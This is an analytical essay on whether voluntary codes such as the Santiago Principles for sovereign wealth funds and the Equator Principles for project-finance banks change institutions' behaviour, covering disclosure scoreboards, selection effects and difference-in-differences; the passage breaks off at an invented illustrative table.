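# Do Voluntary Codes Change the Behavior of Powerful State-Linked Institutions?

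## What voluntary codes are and what it means for one to work

A voluntary code is a published set of rules that an institution chooses to accept and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments, trade associations and campaign groups have written such codes for chemical plants, forests, fisheries and banks, and several codes cover institutions that states own or control. An institution that formally accepts a code is called a signatory. Some signatories are among the largest investors and companies in the world, and many of them could ignore a rule they disliked with little consequence. It is hard to explain why they sign, and harder to explain why any of them would follow the rules when doing so is against their interests.

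In the years before 2007, politicians in the United States and Europe worried that sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that governments own) from the Gulf and China were investing for geopolitical ends. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Dixon, Schena and Capapé (2022) describe how this episode led to the Santiago Principles, a code of governance and disclosure. They argue that the funds' acceptance abroad still depends on behaving as markets expect of a commercial investor. On this account, a fund signs because it wants acceptance in foreign markets, which its own government cannot grant. That explains signing better than it explains compliance, because a fund could win acceptance without following the code if host governments check only whether it has signed.

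### Which codes and which institutions

A code is voluntary if no law requires anyone to join it, even if some members join reluctantly. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programs, uses the word this way even when a firm's customers or critics push it hard to join. For example, American carmakers require their main suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The standard is still voluntary in this sense, although a supplier that wants the contract has little choice.

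A state-linked institution is a body that a government owns or controls, or that depends heavily on a government as backer or customer. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which holds more than $1 trillion, is a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund that holds financial assets, usually at least partly abroad. Saudi Aramco, the oil producer, is a state-owned company. The Export-Import Bank of the United States is an export credit agency, a government body that lends to foreign buyers of its country's exports or insures such loans. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is a state-owned bank. Banks of this size also do project finance, lending for one large project and taking repayment mainly from its earnings. The Equator Principles are a voluntary code for such loans. The definition also covers private firms that depend heavily on a government, including some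 AI companies. These companies' frontier AI safety frameworks are published rules for testing their most capable models and for what the company will do if the models prove dangerous. Each framework is a voluntary code with a single signatory.

These institutions have grown. Peterson's *Attribution and Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) puts the number of sovereign wealth funds at over 100 and their total assets at more than $15 trillion. The number of state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest by revenue has quadrupled since 2000, according to the OECD's *What can governments do to help state-owned enterprises lead by example* (2024). The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich economies that also writes codes.

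### What state ownership changes

A private company that breaks a public promise may face a lawsuit, a shareholder revolt or action by a regulator. State ownership weakens all of these pressures, some more than others.

The protection from lawsuits is partial. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally makes foreign states immune from the courts. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, "foreign state" includes a separate legal body in which a foreign government owns most of the shares, unless the body is American or was created under a third country's law. The immunity does not cover commercial activity, which judges identify by the nature of the act, not its purpose.

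Much of what a sovereign wealth fund does looks commercial. In a lawsuit over LIV Golf, a golf circuit that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund finances, the rival PGA Tour demanded evidence from the fund. The fund claimed immunity, and in April 2023 a federal judge in California ruled against it. *Discovery and Immunity*, an analysis of the ruling on the Transnational Litigation Blog (TLB), describes limits on what a court can do if a foreign state outside the case still refuses to comply, because the state's property is presumptively safe from seizure and some judges hesitate to impose fines that nobody can collect. The PGA Tour also complained that the kingdom and its fund claim immunity or waive it depending on which helps them in a given deal (Fortune, 2023).

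Shareholder pressure is also weaker. The OECD (2024) notes in its guidelines on the governance of state-owned companies that their managers may not face the threats of takeover and bankruptcy that discipline managers in private firms. Sovereign wealth funds face even less outside pressure. Dixon and colleagues define them as liable only to the state, whereas public pension funds have members with claims on them.

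The state that owns an institution also makes the law. When a regulator acts against a company that its own government controls, one part of the state is pursuing another, and the OECD's non-binding guidelines identify the resulting friction as an enforcement problem. State ownership can also help a code work. A finance minister who wants the national fund to follow a code can probably make that happen faster than a trade association could move a reluctant private member. But if the owner is indifferent, the pressure has to come from foreign governments, lenders and business partners whose cooperation the institution needs.

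### Signing, disclosing, complying and changing

People who say that a code "works" may mean any of four things:

- **Signing.** The institution formally accepts the code.
- **Disclosure compliance.** The institution publishes what the code requires it to publish.
- **Conduct compliance.** The institution acts as the code requires, whether or not it publishes anything.
- **Effect.** Signatories behave differently from how they would have behaved without the code. The size of that difference is the effect.

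An assessor can check whether an institution signed a code, read its reports and, with more difficulty, investigate its conduct. Measuring the code's effect also requires estimating how the institution would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe that, which is probably why so many assessments don't measure effect.

Suppose a state-owned bank that lends for power stations finances six coal plants in 2017. Gas then becomes cheaper, the government drops its coal program, and from 2020 the bank finances no coal and has no plans to. In 2022 it signs a code whose members promise to lend nothing for new coal plants and to publish every power project they finance. Each year it publishes an accurate list on time, with no coal plants on it. The bank earns full marks for signing, disclosure and conduct. But it would have financed no coal plants in 2023 even without the code, so the code did not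 change its coal lending. A brochure comparing 2017 with 2023 could still correctly show a fall of six plants.

If the bank's reputation improves as a result, this is window dressing, which means that signing or reporting, even truthfully, makes an institution look better while its conduct stays the same. A code is binding, whether or not it is law, when it makes a signatory take on a burden it would otherwise have avoided, and the only burden this bank has taken on is the paperwork.

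A code can also change a bank's behavior even when the bank doesn't fully comply. Suppose another bank plans to finance ten coal plants, signs the same code, cancels six of the loans because of it and goes ahead with four. The bank has broken its promise four times, but the code has still stopped six plants. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* describes compliance and effect as separate scales, and a rule can be high or low on either.

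Treaties offer real examples. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points to the whaling agreements, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, which means actual compliance was lower than it appeared. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states fully complied with many environmental treaties because lower output had reduced pollution.

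*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a reason to expect many cases like the whaling one. Governments choose their treaties, so a high compliance rate may mean only that nobody promised anything difficult. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. The same question applies to a code whose future signatories helped to write it.

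### Why a code might work, and why it might not

Most research on voluntary codes concerns private firms and pollution. It applies only partly to state-linked institutions, but the main theories come from it.

Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary program as a club. Some customers, lenders and regulators would reward a well-behaved firm if they could identify one, but they cannot observe what happens in its plants, and the firm can break its own promises. Membership in a club with demanding rules and some way of catching violators helps them identify such firms. In return for obeying the rules, a firm gets a reputation that non-members cannot share. The reward may be uneven. For example, investors might not value a chemical company more for joining but still value it less for staying out.

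Clubs can also offer members more tangible benefits than a good reputation. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined 33/50, its voluntary program on toxic chemicals, yet Potoski and Prakash cite a finding that inspection rates fell by 6.6 percent for participants and rose by 8 percent for everyone else. Bigger rewards do not reliably attract more members, however. In *Government Clubs*, Nash found that the government programs with the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies design them. This fits a tension in club theory. Strict rules make membership more valuable but also more burdensome, so a demanding code can end up with very few members, while a code that attracts many may require too little of them to mean much.

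Another school puts less weight on rewards. It holds that managers learn new techniques when they meet their peers, and may come to see the code's standard as the way a decent firm operates. The United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility program, rests on this idea. The treaty scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school make a similar argument about governments. They think most breaches come from vague rules, weak administrative capacity or events outside anyone's control, so advice and money do more good than punishment.

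Firms may instead change their behavior because they fear new laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms restrain themselves so that voters will not bother to demand regulation. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, they found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their toxic pollution. This mechanism is harder to apply to state-linked institutions, because the government threatening to regulate them may also own them.

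Pessimists first point to selection, the tendency of institutions that already behave well to be the ones that join. It makes a code look effective even when it has not changed how its members act. Poor performers also have a motive to join, because membership gives them cover. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association created in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to adopt it. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits, firms graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. King and Lenox describe how such a scheme can become a smoke screen, because once every firm belongs, outsiders can no longer see the small differences that would have shown them which firms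 to worry about. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to regulate themselves.

A code can also delay law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, in which fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when a whole industry had joined. If a law would have passed without the code, the code's effect must be measured against what signatories would have done under that law. A code that improved their conduct a little could therefore still have a negative effect.

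The evidence so far doesn't fully support either side. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 US facilities, found that those that joined ISO 14001 became better at obeying environmental regulations. Their later review found modest gains from ISO 14001 in several countries, but no discernible effect from Responsible Care or from Sustainable Slopes, the American ski industry's program. ISO 14001 certification requires an outside audit, while Responsible Care at the time relied on self-assessment. The programs differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that outside audits help, but it fits what Andrew King, who worked on the Responsible Care study, says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He says that effective programs draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that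 the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

In theory, ambitious codes need this kind of backing more than timid ones do. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. They agree on a cut, and if either cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. As the agreed cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, and under their assumptions even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern matters for voluntary codes, which carry no legal penalty. Unless something else penalizes cheating, the promises will probably stay small.

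### The assessor's questions

Anyone judging a particular code can ask the following questions in order. The first relies on the evidence that is easiest to collect and easiest for a signatory to make look good.

1. **What do signatories disclose?** Reports are public and simple to score. A missing report is informative; a complete one establishes disclosure compliance and nothing further.
2. **Who joined?** If the signatories were already ahead of their peers, a gap between members and non-members is no evidence of effect. One partial remedy is difference-in-differences, the change among signatories minus the change among comparable non-signatories over the same period.
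3. **What happened when compliance was costly?** Years in which the rules and the institution's interests pointed the same way reveal very little. One profitable deal that the code forbade is worth more as evidence than a decade of easy reports.
4. **What can outsiders measure?** Smoke from a chimney or cleared forest on a satellite image does not depend on the signatory's honesty.
5. **What enforces the code?** Someone has to be able to impose a cost, whether a lender, a foreign government, a customer or the state that owns the institution, and has to have some reason to do it.
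6. **Who left the code, or rewrote it?** An institution that finds a rule too expensive can break it, resign or get the text changed. Only a breach shows up in a compliance score.

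## Scoring sovereign wealth funds against the Santiago Principles

Disclosure is the first thing an assessor can check, and sovereign wealth funds are a good test case because the Santiago Principles rely heavily on publication and outsiders have graded the funds since 2008. The grades have mostly risen, but it is much less clear that the Principles caused the rise.

### How the funds came to write a code

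In 2005 the state-owned China National Offshore Oil Corporation bid for the American oil producer Unocal. Around the same time Dubai Ports World, also state-owned, bought the British company P&O and with it contracts to manage American ports. Both deals met opposition in Washington over national security. The Chinese company withdrew its bid, and Dubai Ports World sold the port contracts. Neither buyer was a sovereign wealth fund, but US Treasury officials feared a similar reaction to such funds, which were growing quickly on high oil prices and Asian trade surpluses.

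The fullest account of what followed is *The origin of Santiago Principles®*, which draws on interviews with participants. It gives the funds' own view, since it comes from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), the association that promotes the code. In June 2007 Clay Lowery, a senior Treasury official, publicly proposed a set of best practices. The Treasury then approached two funds it already knew well, Singapore's GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. Abu Dhabi had its own reason to agree, because it worried that host countries (the countries where the funds invest) would misread its aims and impose new restrictions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) convened a working group of 26 funds and lent it a small staff. Some of the funds had not known that other members existed. The group wrote the text between April and October 2008, presented 24 principles that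 October, and named them after the capital of Chile.

The funds offered transparency about how they were run and a commitment to invest for financial return, and they wanted open markets in exchange. Dixon, in *The Santiago Principles® Face Their Biggest Test Yet*, describes the host countries' half of this bargain as an implicit promise. Even a fund that published everything therefore had no way to hold a host government to it.

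Behrendt (2014), in *Santiago Compliance Index 2014*, calls the code a social licence to operate and notes a disagreement about how a fund earns it. Some people think signing is enough, some think the fund must also publish information about itself, and some want an independent party to verify what it publishes. The drafters favored publication and left verification optional. Under Principle 16, a fund should disclose its "governance framework and objectives", including how its managers are independent of the government that owns it. Under Principle 17, it should publicly disclose "relevant financial information" so that outsiders can see that it invests on economic grounds. Principle 24 calls for a "regular review" of how the fund applies the code, but the fund and its owner choose whether to publish the result or bring in an outside reviewer.

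The word "relevant" gives a fund a lot of discretion. So does Principle 19, although it looks like a rule of conduct. Under it, investment decisions should aim for the best financial return for the risk. A sub-principle then permits other considerations as long as the fund sets them out in its investment policy and publishes them. The drafters' commentary is about social, ethical, environmental and religious limits, but Behrendt points out that the wording also allows political aims, and he calls it a back door. On this reading, a fund that announced it was buying foreign ports for strategic reasons would comply.

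### Reviews without grades

The forum took several years to make self-assessment under Principle 24 routine. In 2013 its board urged members to assess themselves every year, and it soon made a self-assessment a condition of entry for new members. In 2016 it asked every full member for one and, because the work was demanding, moved to a three-year cycle. The first full batch went online in early 2017. Each document describes how the fund applies each of the 24 principles.

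The forum publishes these documents but doesn't grade them. IFSWF's *Self-Assessment FAQs* explains that members differ so much in their mandates and relations with government that any score would be "ultimately subjective". The secretariat checks that each member completes the exercise and follows common guidelines. The same page acknowledges that there is "no external oversight of the process", although some members hire their own auditors.

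The latest round with a published review appears to be from 2022. Schena and Collins report in *Implementing the Santiago Principles* that every eligible full member submitted a self-assessment. A Russian fund was ineligible because sanctions barred the forum, a British company, from serving it. The 27 members that had also submitted a self-assessment in 2019 had all made material updates, and nearly half of the updates were significant.

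These percentages measure how much the funds edited their text, so they can't establish progress. The review compared each document with its predecessor and looked for content that the fund had added or removed on subjects such as ownership, mandate and risk. A fund that deleted its explanation of how the government withdraws money could therefore count as having made a significant update. The review does report better disclosure overall and gives reasonable examples, such as more links to official documents.

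IFSWF members were drafting a fourth round of self-assessments in mid-2025, according to the *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025) from Global SWF, a New York data firm that tracks state-owned investors. The forum's FAQ gives a three-year cycle, but on *Santiago Principle Self-Assessments*, the page that hosts the documents, the forum asks members to review them every two years.

### How to build a score

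Because the forum would not grade its members, others did. Anyone who builds a disclosure score has to choose the questions, decide what counts as evidence and how to score partial answers, and combine the answers into one number.

Edwin Truman, an economist and former US Treasury official, released his first scoreboard in April 2008, before the Santiago Principles existed, and their drafters drew on his work. His *Sovereign Wealth Fund Transparency and Accountability Explored* scores a fund from zero to one on each of 33 elements, in steps of a quarter, and scales the total to 100. Behrendt grades a fund from A to D against all 24 principles. Global SWF asks 25 yes-or-no questions worth four percentage points each. Ten cover governance, ten cover sustainability and five cover resilience, including whether the fund has a policy on withdrawals. All three graders rely on public documents.

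If a fund hires an independent auditor every year but doesn't publish the report, its marks depend on the scoring system. Truman has separate elements for regular, independent and published audits, so the fund earns two marks out of three. Global SWF asks only whether audited accounts are public, so the fund gets no mark. Behrendt counts the unpublished accounts as one of several gaps that can limit a fund to a C. Such cases are common. On Truman's 2015 scoreboard, the average mark was 82 percent for having independent audits and 58 percent for publishing them.

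The choice of questions matters even more. The table follows six funds across the three systems.

| Fund | Behrendt, 2014 | Truman, 2015 | Global SWF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Superannuation Fund | A- | 94 | 100 |
| Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority | B+ | 76 | 100 |
| Petroleum Fund of Timor-Leste | A | 88 | 48 |
| Heritage and Stabilisation Fund, Trinidad and Tobago | A- | 81 | 44 |
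| Pula Fund, Botswana | B+ | 59 | 28 |
| Libyan Investment Authority | C | 23 | 84 |

Some of these differences come from real changes over a decade, such as Libya's fund publishing far more than it used to. But Timor-Leste's fund probably did not go from exemplary to mediocre. Two-fifths of Global SWF's questions are about subjects such as net-zero targets and sustainability reports, which the Santiago Principles barely cover. Global SWF's *2024 GSR Scoreboard* (2024) records that Botswana's fund lost its only sustainability point in 2024, when the firm introduced new questions. The governance part of the score is therefore a better measure of compliance with the Santiago Principles than the total.

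Even a grader who sticks to the code has to interpret it. Behrendt counts four principles that contain no explicit request for disclosure, but he scores funds on them anyway because he takes openness to be the document's general aim. Kuwait's fund is harder to score. Kuwaiti law forbids it to publish its finances, and IFSWF's *The Santiago Principles* describes the code as subordinate to local law, so the fund could argue that it complies fully. Behrendt accepts explanations for non-compliance in principle, but he did not think this one made up for so large a gap, and he gave the fund a C.

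### Eighteen funds and 38 percent of the money

In October 2014 the code had 31 signatories. Behrendt rated nine of them fully compliant, nine broadly compliant, eight partially compliant and one, Qatar's fund, non-compliant. He left four unrated. So he rated 18 of the 31, or 58 percent, at least broadly compliant.

A count of signatories gives Nigeria's $1 billion fund the same weight as China's $653 billion fund. The same 18 funds held $1,537 billion of the $4,092 billion that all signatories managed, or about 38 percent (39 percent using Behrendt's rounded totals). The eight partially compliant funds held 52 percent and included four of the five largest signatories: the China Investment Corporation, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the Kuwait Investment Authority and GIC.

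Counting funds is the better way to judge how many institutions the code has persuaded to open up. Weighting them by assets is more useful to a host government that wants to know who is buying its companies. By that measure, most of the money in 2014 came from funds that did not publish basic information such as audited accounts or rates of return.

The weighted figure also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on Norway's fund, which held $841 billion, more than half of the compliant total. Without it, the other 17 compliant funds held 21 percent of the remaining assets. Norway's fund left the forum in 2016. If nothing else had changed since 2014, its departure would have cut the compliant share from 38 to 21 percent, even though no fund had reduced its disclosure.

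Behrendt says that a low grade means a fund has not demonstrated its independence in public documents, and that such a fund may still be well run and free of political direction. A high grade does not prove independence either. He rated Angola's fund broadly compliant while noting that the country's president approved its investment policy, budgets and staffing policy. A decade later, Global SWF cited that fund's dealings with an outside asset manager, Quantum Global, as the kind of case that its own question on choosing managers is meant to prevent.

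Funds also tailor their public statements to their audience. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority said it invested without reference to the government that owns it. Behrendt doubts this is quite right, since a fund of that size has to coordinate with the emirate's economic policy, and Principle 3 calls for such coordination. The fund seems to have claimed more independence than the code recommends, presumably because independence appeals to foreigners.

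### Have the scores risen?

Truman's scoreboard gives the longest series. The 33 funds that he first scored in 2007 and that remained on the scoreboard averaged 51 that year, 58 in 2009, 59 in 2012 and 67 in 2015. Following the same funds over time prevents new entrants from changing the average. The funds that Truman added in 2009 and 2012 also improved.

The 16-point average gain covers only the funds that remained on the scoreboard. In 2015 Truman dropped four funds that he had scored in all three earlier editions. He could find no public information about the funds of São Tomé and Príncipe and Sudan, while those in Venezuela and Kazakhstan seemed to be emptying fast and published little. Funds that stopped disclosing information were therefore removed from the average instead of lowering it. In the extreme case that all four had scored 51 in 2007 and zero in 2015, the gain for the whole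 group would have been about 9 points. The true gain is probably much closer to 16, since running out of money is not really a disclosure failure. Truman also thinks that a change in his scoring elements slightly inflated the 2007 scores, which would make the true gain a little larger.

The next edition used 2019 data and covered 64 funds. Maire, Mazarei and Truman (2021), in *Sovereign wealth funds are growing more slowly, and governance issues remain*, found that average scores had continued to improve. This edition seems to have been the last, because nobody was updating the scoreboard by 2025.

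Global SWF's average score for sovereign wealth funds rose from 42 percent in 2020, when the series began, to 53 percent in 2024, and stayed at 53 percent in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the funds' governance score fell from 7.0 to 6.8 out of ten, while their sustainability score rose from 4.0 to 4.3. The governance decline is small, equal to about twenty fewer "yes" answers out of a thousand across the 100 funds in the sample, but governance is the part of the score closest to the Santiago Principles.

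The firm's explanation is that several funds had become more domestic and more opaque. It found that state-owned investors free to invest at home or abroad, including pension funds, put 38 percent of their capital into their own economies in the first half of 2025, up from an average of 27 percent over the previous five years. If the funds accepted the code to gain access to foreign markets, a fund that is turning toward home has less reason to follow it. One year of data can't establish that, but it is what one would expect from the 2008 bargain.

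In July 2026 Global SWF reported that governance, including transparency, had stayed flat. This is an average across 200 state-owned investors, which in previous editions were half sovereign wealth funds and half public pension funds, so we can't tell from it whether the sovereign funds made up the lost ground. Global SWF (2026) also announced that the overall average had "slightly increased to 60%", but the 2025 edition had put it at 61%. The firm replaced three of its 25 questions between the two editions, and it may have recalculated the earlier year with the new ones, as it did after a similar change in 2024. One of the new questions is about the use of artificial intelligence, which is unrelated to the Santiago Principles.

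### What pushed the scores up

Funds almost certainly publish more than they did in 2007. The case for crediting the code is weaker than the rising averages suggest.

The timing of the gains is one reason to doubt that the code by itself produced disclosure. Seven of the 16 points that Truman's 33 funds gained came between 2007 and 2009, when politicians in host countries were watching the funds closely. Truman says that the funds were responding both to his scoreboard and to the new code. From 2009 to 2012, when the code was in force and the forum was running, the average rose by only one point.

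Scores rose eight points over the following three years. The code more plausibly explains this rise, since the forum had just begun to press its members for self-assessments. But Truman uses self-assessments as evidence, and fifteen members published theirs in November 2014. A member could therefore gain points by including information in its self-assessment that it had never put on its website, which is a real but modest improvement in disclosure.

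It also gives forum members an advantage when Truman compares them with non-members. In 2015 the 32 members had a higher average score than the 28 non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant. Truman still thinks membership probably helped. Members did not act as if it mattered much, since only 20 of the 32 mentioned the forum on their websites.

Later comparisons are no more favorable to the code. Global SWF's *Call for Action* (2023), a statement by critics of the code, reports that on Truman's 2019 scoreboard forum members outscored non-members but scored lower than seven founding funds that had left. Open funds evidently did not need the forum to stay open. The statement's figures also allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. Between 2020 and 2023, members' governance scores on Global SWF's scale rose 1.4 points, from 5.9 to 7.3 out of ten, while non-members'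 rose 1.3 points, from 5.5 to 6.8. The estimated effect of membership is therefore 0.1 points, or one extra "yes" for every ten funds.

That calculation is weak evidence about the code's effect. The code was twelve years old by 2020, so the starting scores already include any early effect. Funds also joined and left the forum during the period compared. Non-members can copy the code too, and comparing members with them then hides part of its effect. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, doesn't belong to the forum but publishes a self-assessment against the Santiago Principles. A comparison for the years around 2008 would matter most, but it may be impossible because the founding members then managed about three-quarters of all sovereign wealth, leaving few comparable funds outside the forum.

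The graders openly put pressure on the funds they score. Truman wanted his scoreboard to push funds toward openness. Global SWF sends each fund a draft scorecard and gives it five weeks to respond. By 2025 it had held discussions with 57 investors, some of which sent links that raised their scores, and nine of the 14 largest sovereign funds improved their scores this way that year. Some of them may have published something new because a grader asked for it. Others may only have pointed to a page the grader had overlooked, so that only the score changed. The published averages don't separate these two kinds of improvement. Global SWF also discloses that 45 of the 200 investors it grades are or have been its customers, though it says it treats all investors alike and takes no payment for the scores.

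Finally, funds earn points on all of these scoreboards for documents, and some documents are much easier to produce than others. On Truman's 2015 scoreboard, funds averaged 98 percent on stating an objective and 28 percent on naming the outside firms that manage their money. A fund can raise its score considerably through the easier items. The Public Investment Fund rose from 28 percent on Global SWF's scoreboard in 2020 to 100 percent in 2025, but that rise does not establish how the fund behaves. Global SWF warns in its 2024 edition that ticking boxes does not make a fund "more trustworthy, stable, or successful".

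### The dispute over rewriting the code

In October 2023, fifteen years after the principles were launched, the *Call for Action* asked for a complete rewrite of them. Global SWF's founder organised it, and Truman, Behrendt and the forum's first chief executive signed it. The signatories object that the forum depends on fees from the funds it vouches for, about $30,000 a year from each full member, and that it neither scores the self-assessments nor gives an opinion on them. They also say that some past and present members of its board had yet to publish an annual report or meaningful financial data. They want measurable standards and suggest outside audits by a multilateral or non-profit body. By July 2025 nobody had revised the principles.

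The organiser has an interest too, since his firm sells data and runs a rival scoreboard, but that does not make the complaint about self-assessment wrong. Responsible Care, the chemical industry program with no discernible effect, also relied on self-assessment.

The forum's defenders reply that flexibility made the code possible. In *Understanding the Santiago Principles®*, Das argues that governments with very different legal and political systems would never have accepted rigid rules, and that a fund for smoothing the budget needs different practices from one that saves for future generations. This argument has some merit. Truman concedes that not every element of his scoreboard suits every fund, and he never meant a score of 100 percent to define perfection. The forum has also made room for critics, giving Truman a chapter in its tenth-anniversary history. But while the differences among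 funds are a reason to avoid one rigid checklist, an outside reader could still check whether a fund's explanation of its own practice is complete and true, which is roughly what Behrendt tried to do.

Das's evidence that the code works is harder to accept. Outsiders can't check the precise measures of compliance, which he writes remain proprietary to protect commercial secrets. He points instead to market behavior, including fewer difficulties with investment screening (government reviews of foreign purchases). But Dixon, writing on the forum's own website, says screening is expanding to the point where even excellent governance may not get a fund into some markets. Both could be right if well-governed funds have fewer difficulties than others as screening expands, but neither offers data on that.

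Outside audits would correct the largest weakness of all three scoreboards, which is that none of them can show whether a fund describes itself accurately. Audits would also make membership more demanding, and a fund that dislikes what an auditor might find can leave.

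## Separating the effect of the Equator Principles from the kind of bank that joins

The scoreboards for sovereign wealth funds mostly grade documents. But a bank that signs the Equator Principles promises to lend differently, so an assessor can try to compare the loans made by banks that joined and banks that stayed out. This comparison is difficult because the two groups of banks were different before anyone signed.

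Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003, after campaign groups repeatedly attacked large banks for financing harmful projects. The code had 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138, according to *The Equator Principles* by BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors what banks finance.

### What a bank promises

The fourth and current version of the Equator Principles (2020) has applied to all signatories since October 2020. It covers lending for new projects in any country and industry. It applies to project finance if the project costs at least $10 million. It applies to a corporate loan only if most of the money goes to one project that the company controls, the loan runs for at least two years, and both the total loan and the bank's own share are at least $50 million. Somewhat lighter rules apply to advice, short-term bridge loans and refinancing. The code does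 not cover general corporate lending, so a signatory can lend to a mining company for its overall business without applying it.

Suppose a company asks a bank to finance a dam that would flood several villages in a poor country. The bank first sorts the project by risk. Category A is for projects whose potential harm is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for limited harm that is mostly local and reversible, and Category C is for little or no harm. The dam would almost certainly be in Category A.

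The company must then carry out an environmental and social impact assessment that also covers human rights and climate risks. If it expects the project to emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, it must also examine alternatives with lower emissions. In a poor country, the bank measures the project against the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. In 35 richer countries, it mainly uses national law. Countries qualify for this treatment by belonging to the OECD and having a high income. According to the Equator Principles website, signatories do not themselves assess how well each country protects people and nature. The rule for these countries drew criticism after signatories financed the Dakota Access Pipeline in the United States.

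The company also has to consult the villagers, give them the relevant documents in their own language before construction starts, and set up a complaints procedure. If the dam would displace Indigenous people from their traditional land, the standards call for their free, prior and informed consent. Under the code, consent does not have to be unanimous, and no individual or subgroup has a veto. If the company has negotiated in good faith but it is still unclear whether they consented, the bank decides, with a consultant's advice, whether to accept this as a "justified deviation".

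An independent consultant reviews the assessment and the consultation, and the company agrees to a plan for closing any gaps. The loan contract contains covenants, which are promises the bank can enforce, that the company will obey local environmental and social law, carry out its plans and report at least once a year. Independent experts monitor the project for the life of the loan, but when a bank makes a project-related corporate loan to a government or its agencies, it may do the monitoring itself.

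Covenants give a voluntary code some legal force, but only between the bank and its client. If the client breaks one, the bank works with it to fix the problem, and after an agreed grace period the bank may, but need not, declare a default. The villagers gain no rights against the bank, because the code disclaims liability to anyone.

Finally, the bank promises not to provide project finance or project-related corporate loans to projects that don't comply. But the bank itself judges whether an assessment is adequate and whether a deviation is justified. According to the website, signatories should also assume that any client can comply with "sufficient willingness and time", so refusal is evidently meant to be a last resort.

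Signatories report each year how many deals they closed, by category, industry and region. The minimum requirements don't include the number of loans refused, the number of clients that broke covenants or the projects' effects on the local environment. Full signatories must also commission an independent review at least every three years and publish a summary. The reviewer checks a sample of transactions to see whether the bank's procedures fulfil the code.

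### Who joins

Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the equator*, compared banks that had adopted the Equator Principles with banks that had not. The adopters were significantly larger and had significantly different social, ethical and environmental policies, but the two groups were similar in most other characteristics. Scholtens and Dam concluded that banks use adoption to signal responsible conduct.

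That conclusion points to selection, which makes the code's effect hard to measure. If a bank joins to advertise policies it already has, membership didn't cause those policies. Some of the difference between members and non-members may also have arisen because adopters rewrote their policies to fit the code, and comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Banking on responsibility*, a study of banks' motives, found that some banks stayed out because they considered the code business as usual and didn't want to look like hypocrites. Other banks seem to have joined because they were in trouble. The best evidence on this comes from *Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019), which studied how the code spread among banks that arrange project loans together.

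The data cover 3,845 project finance loans from 2003 to 2014 and 761 lead arrangers, the banks that negotiate a loan and check the borrower. Only 60 of these banks had adopted the code by 2014. Banks usually make large loans in groups called syndicates, so the researchers paired each bank with every partner it had worked with, which gave 18,729 observations. They then estimated how a bank's likelihood of adopting the code in a given year depended on its partners and on public criticism.

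An adopter that often works with a particular non-adopter has a reason to press it to join, because otherwise the adopter must do the environmental checks for both of them. The model's estimated adoption rate after twelve years is 55 percent for banks under strong pressure of this kind and 40 percent for banks under weak pressure. Both figures are far above the 8 percent of arrangers that actually joined. One reason is probably that the model counts pairs, which gives more weight to banks with many partners. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

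Campaigns also affected adoption. BankTrack lists projects it considers harmful as "dodgy deals", and a bank with an average market share was 67 percent more likely to adopt the Principles after financing one. The effect was weaker for banks with larger market shares. Contreras and colleagues suggest that these banks already have a good enough reputation and have more business to lose.

The signatories probably include both banks with unusually good policies and banks with a recent scandal, so an assessor can't tell in advance whether a simple comparison with non-signatories will overstate or understate the effect of the Principles.

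### What difference-in-differences can and cannot remove

Suppose a researcher knows what share of each bank's large projects had a proper environmental assessment before the bank lent any money. The figures below are invented.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that adopted | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Banks that did not | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 35 points | +5 points |

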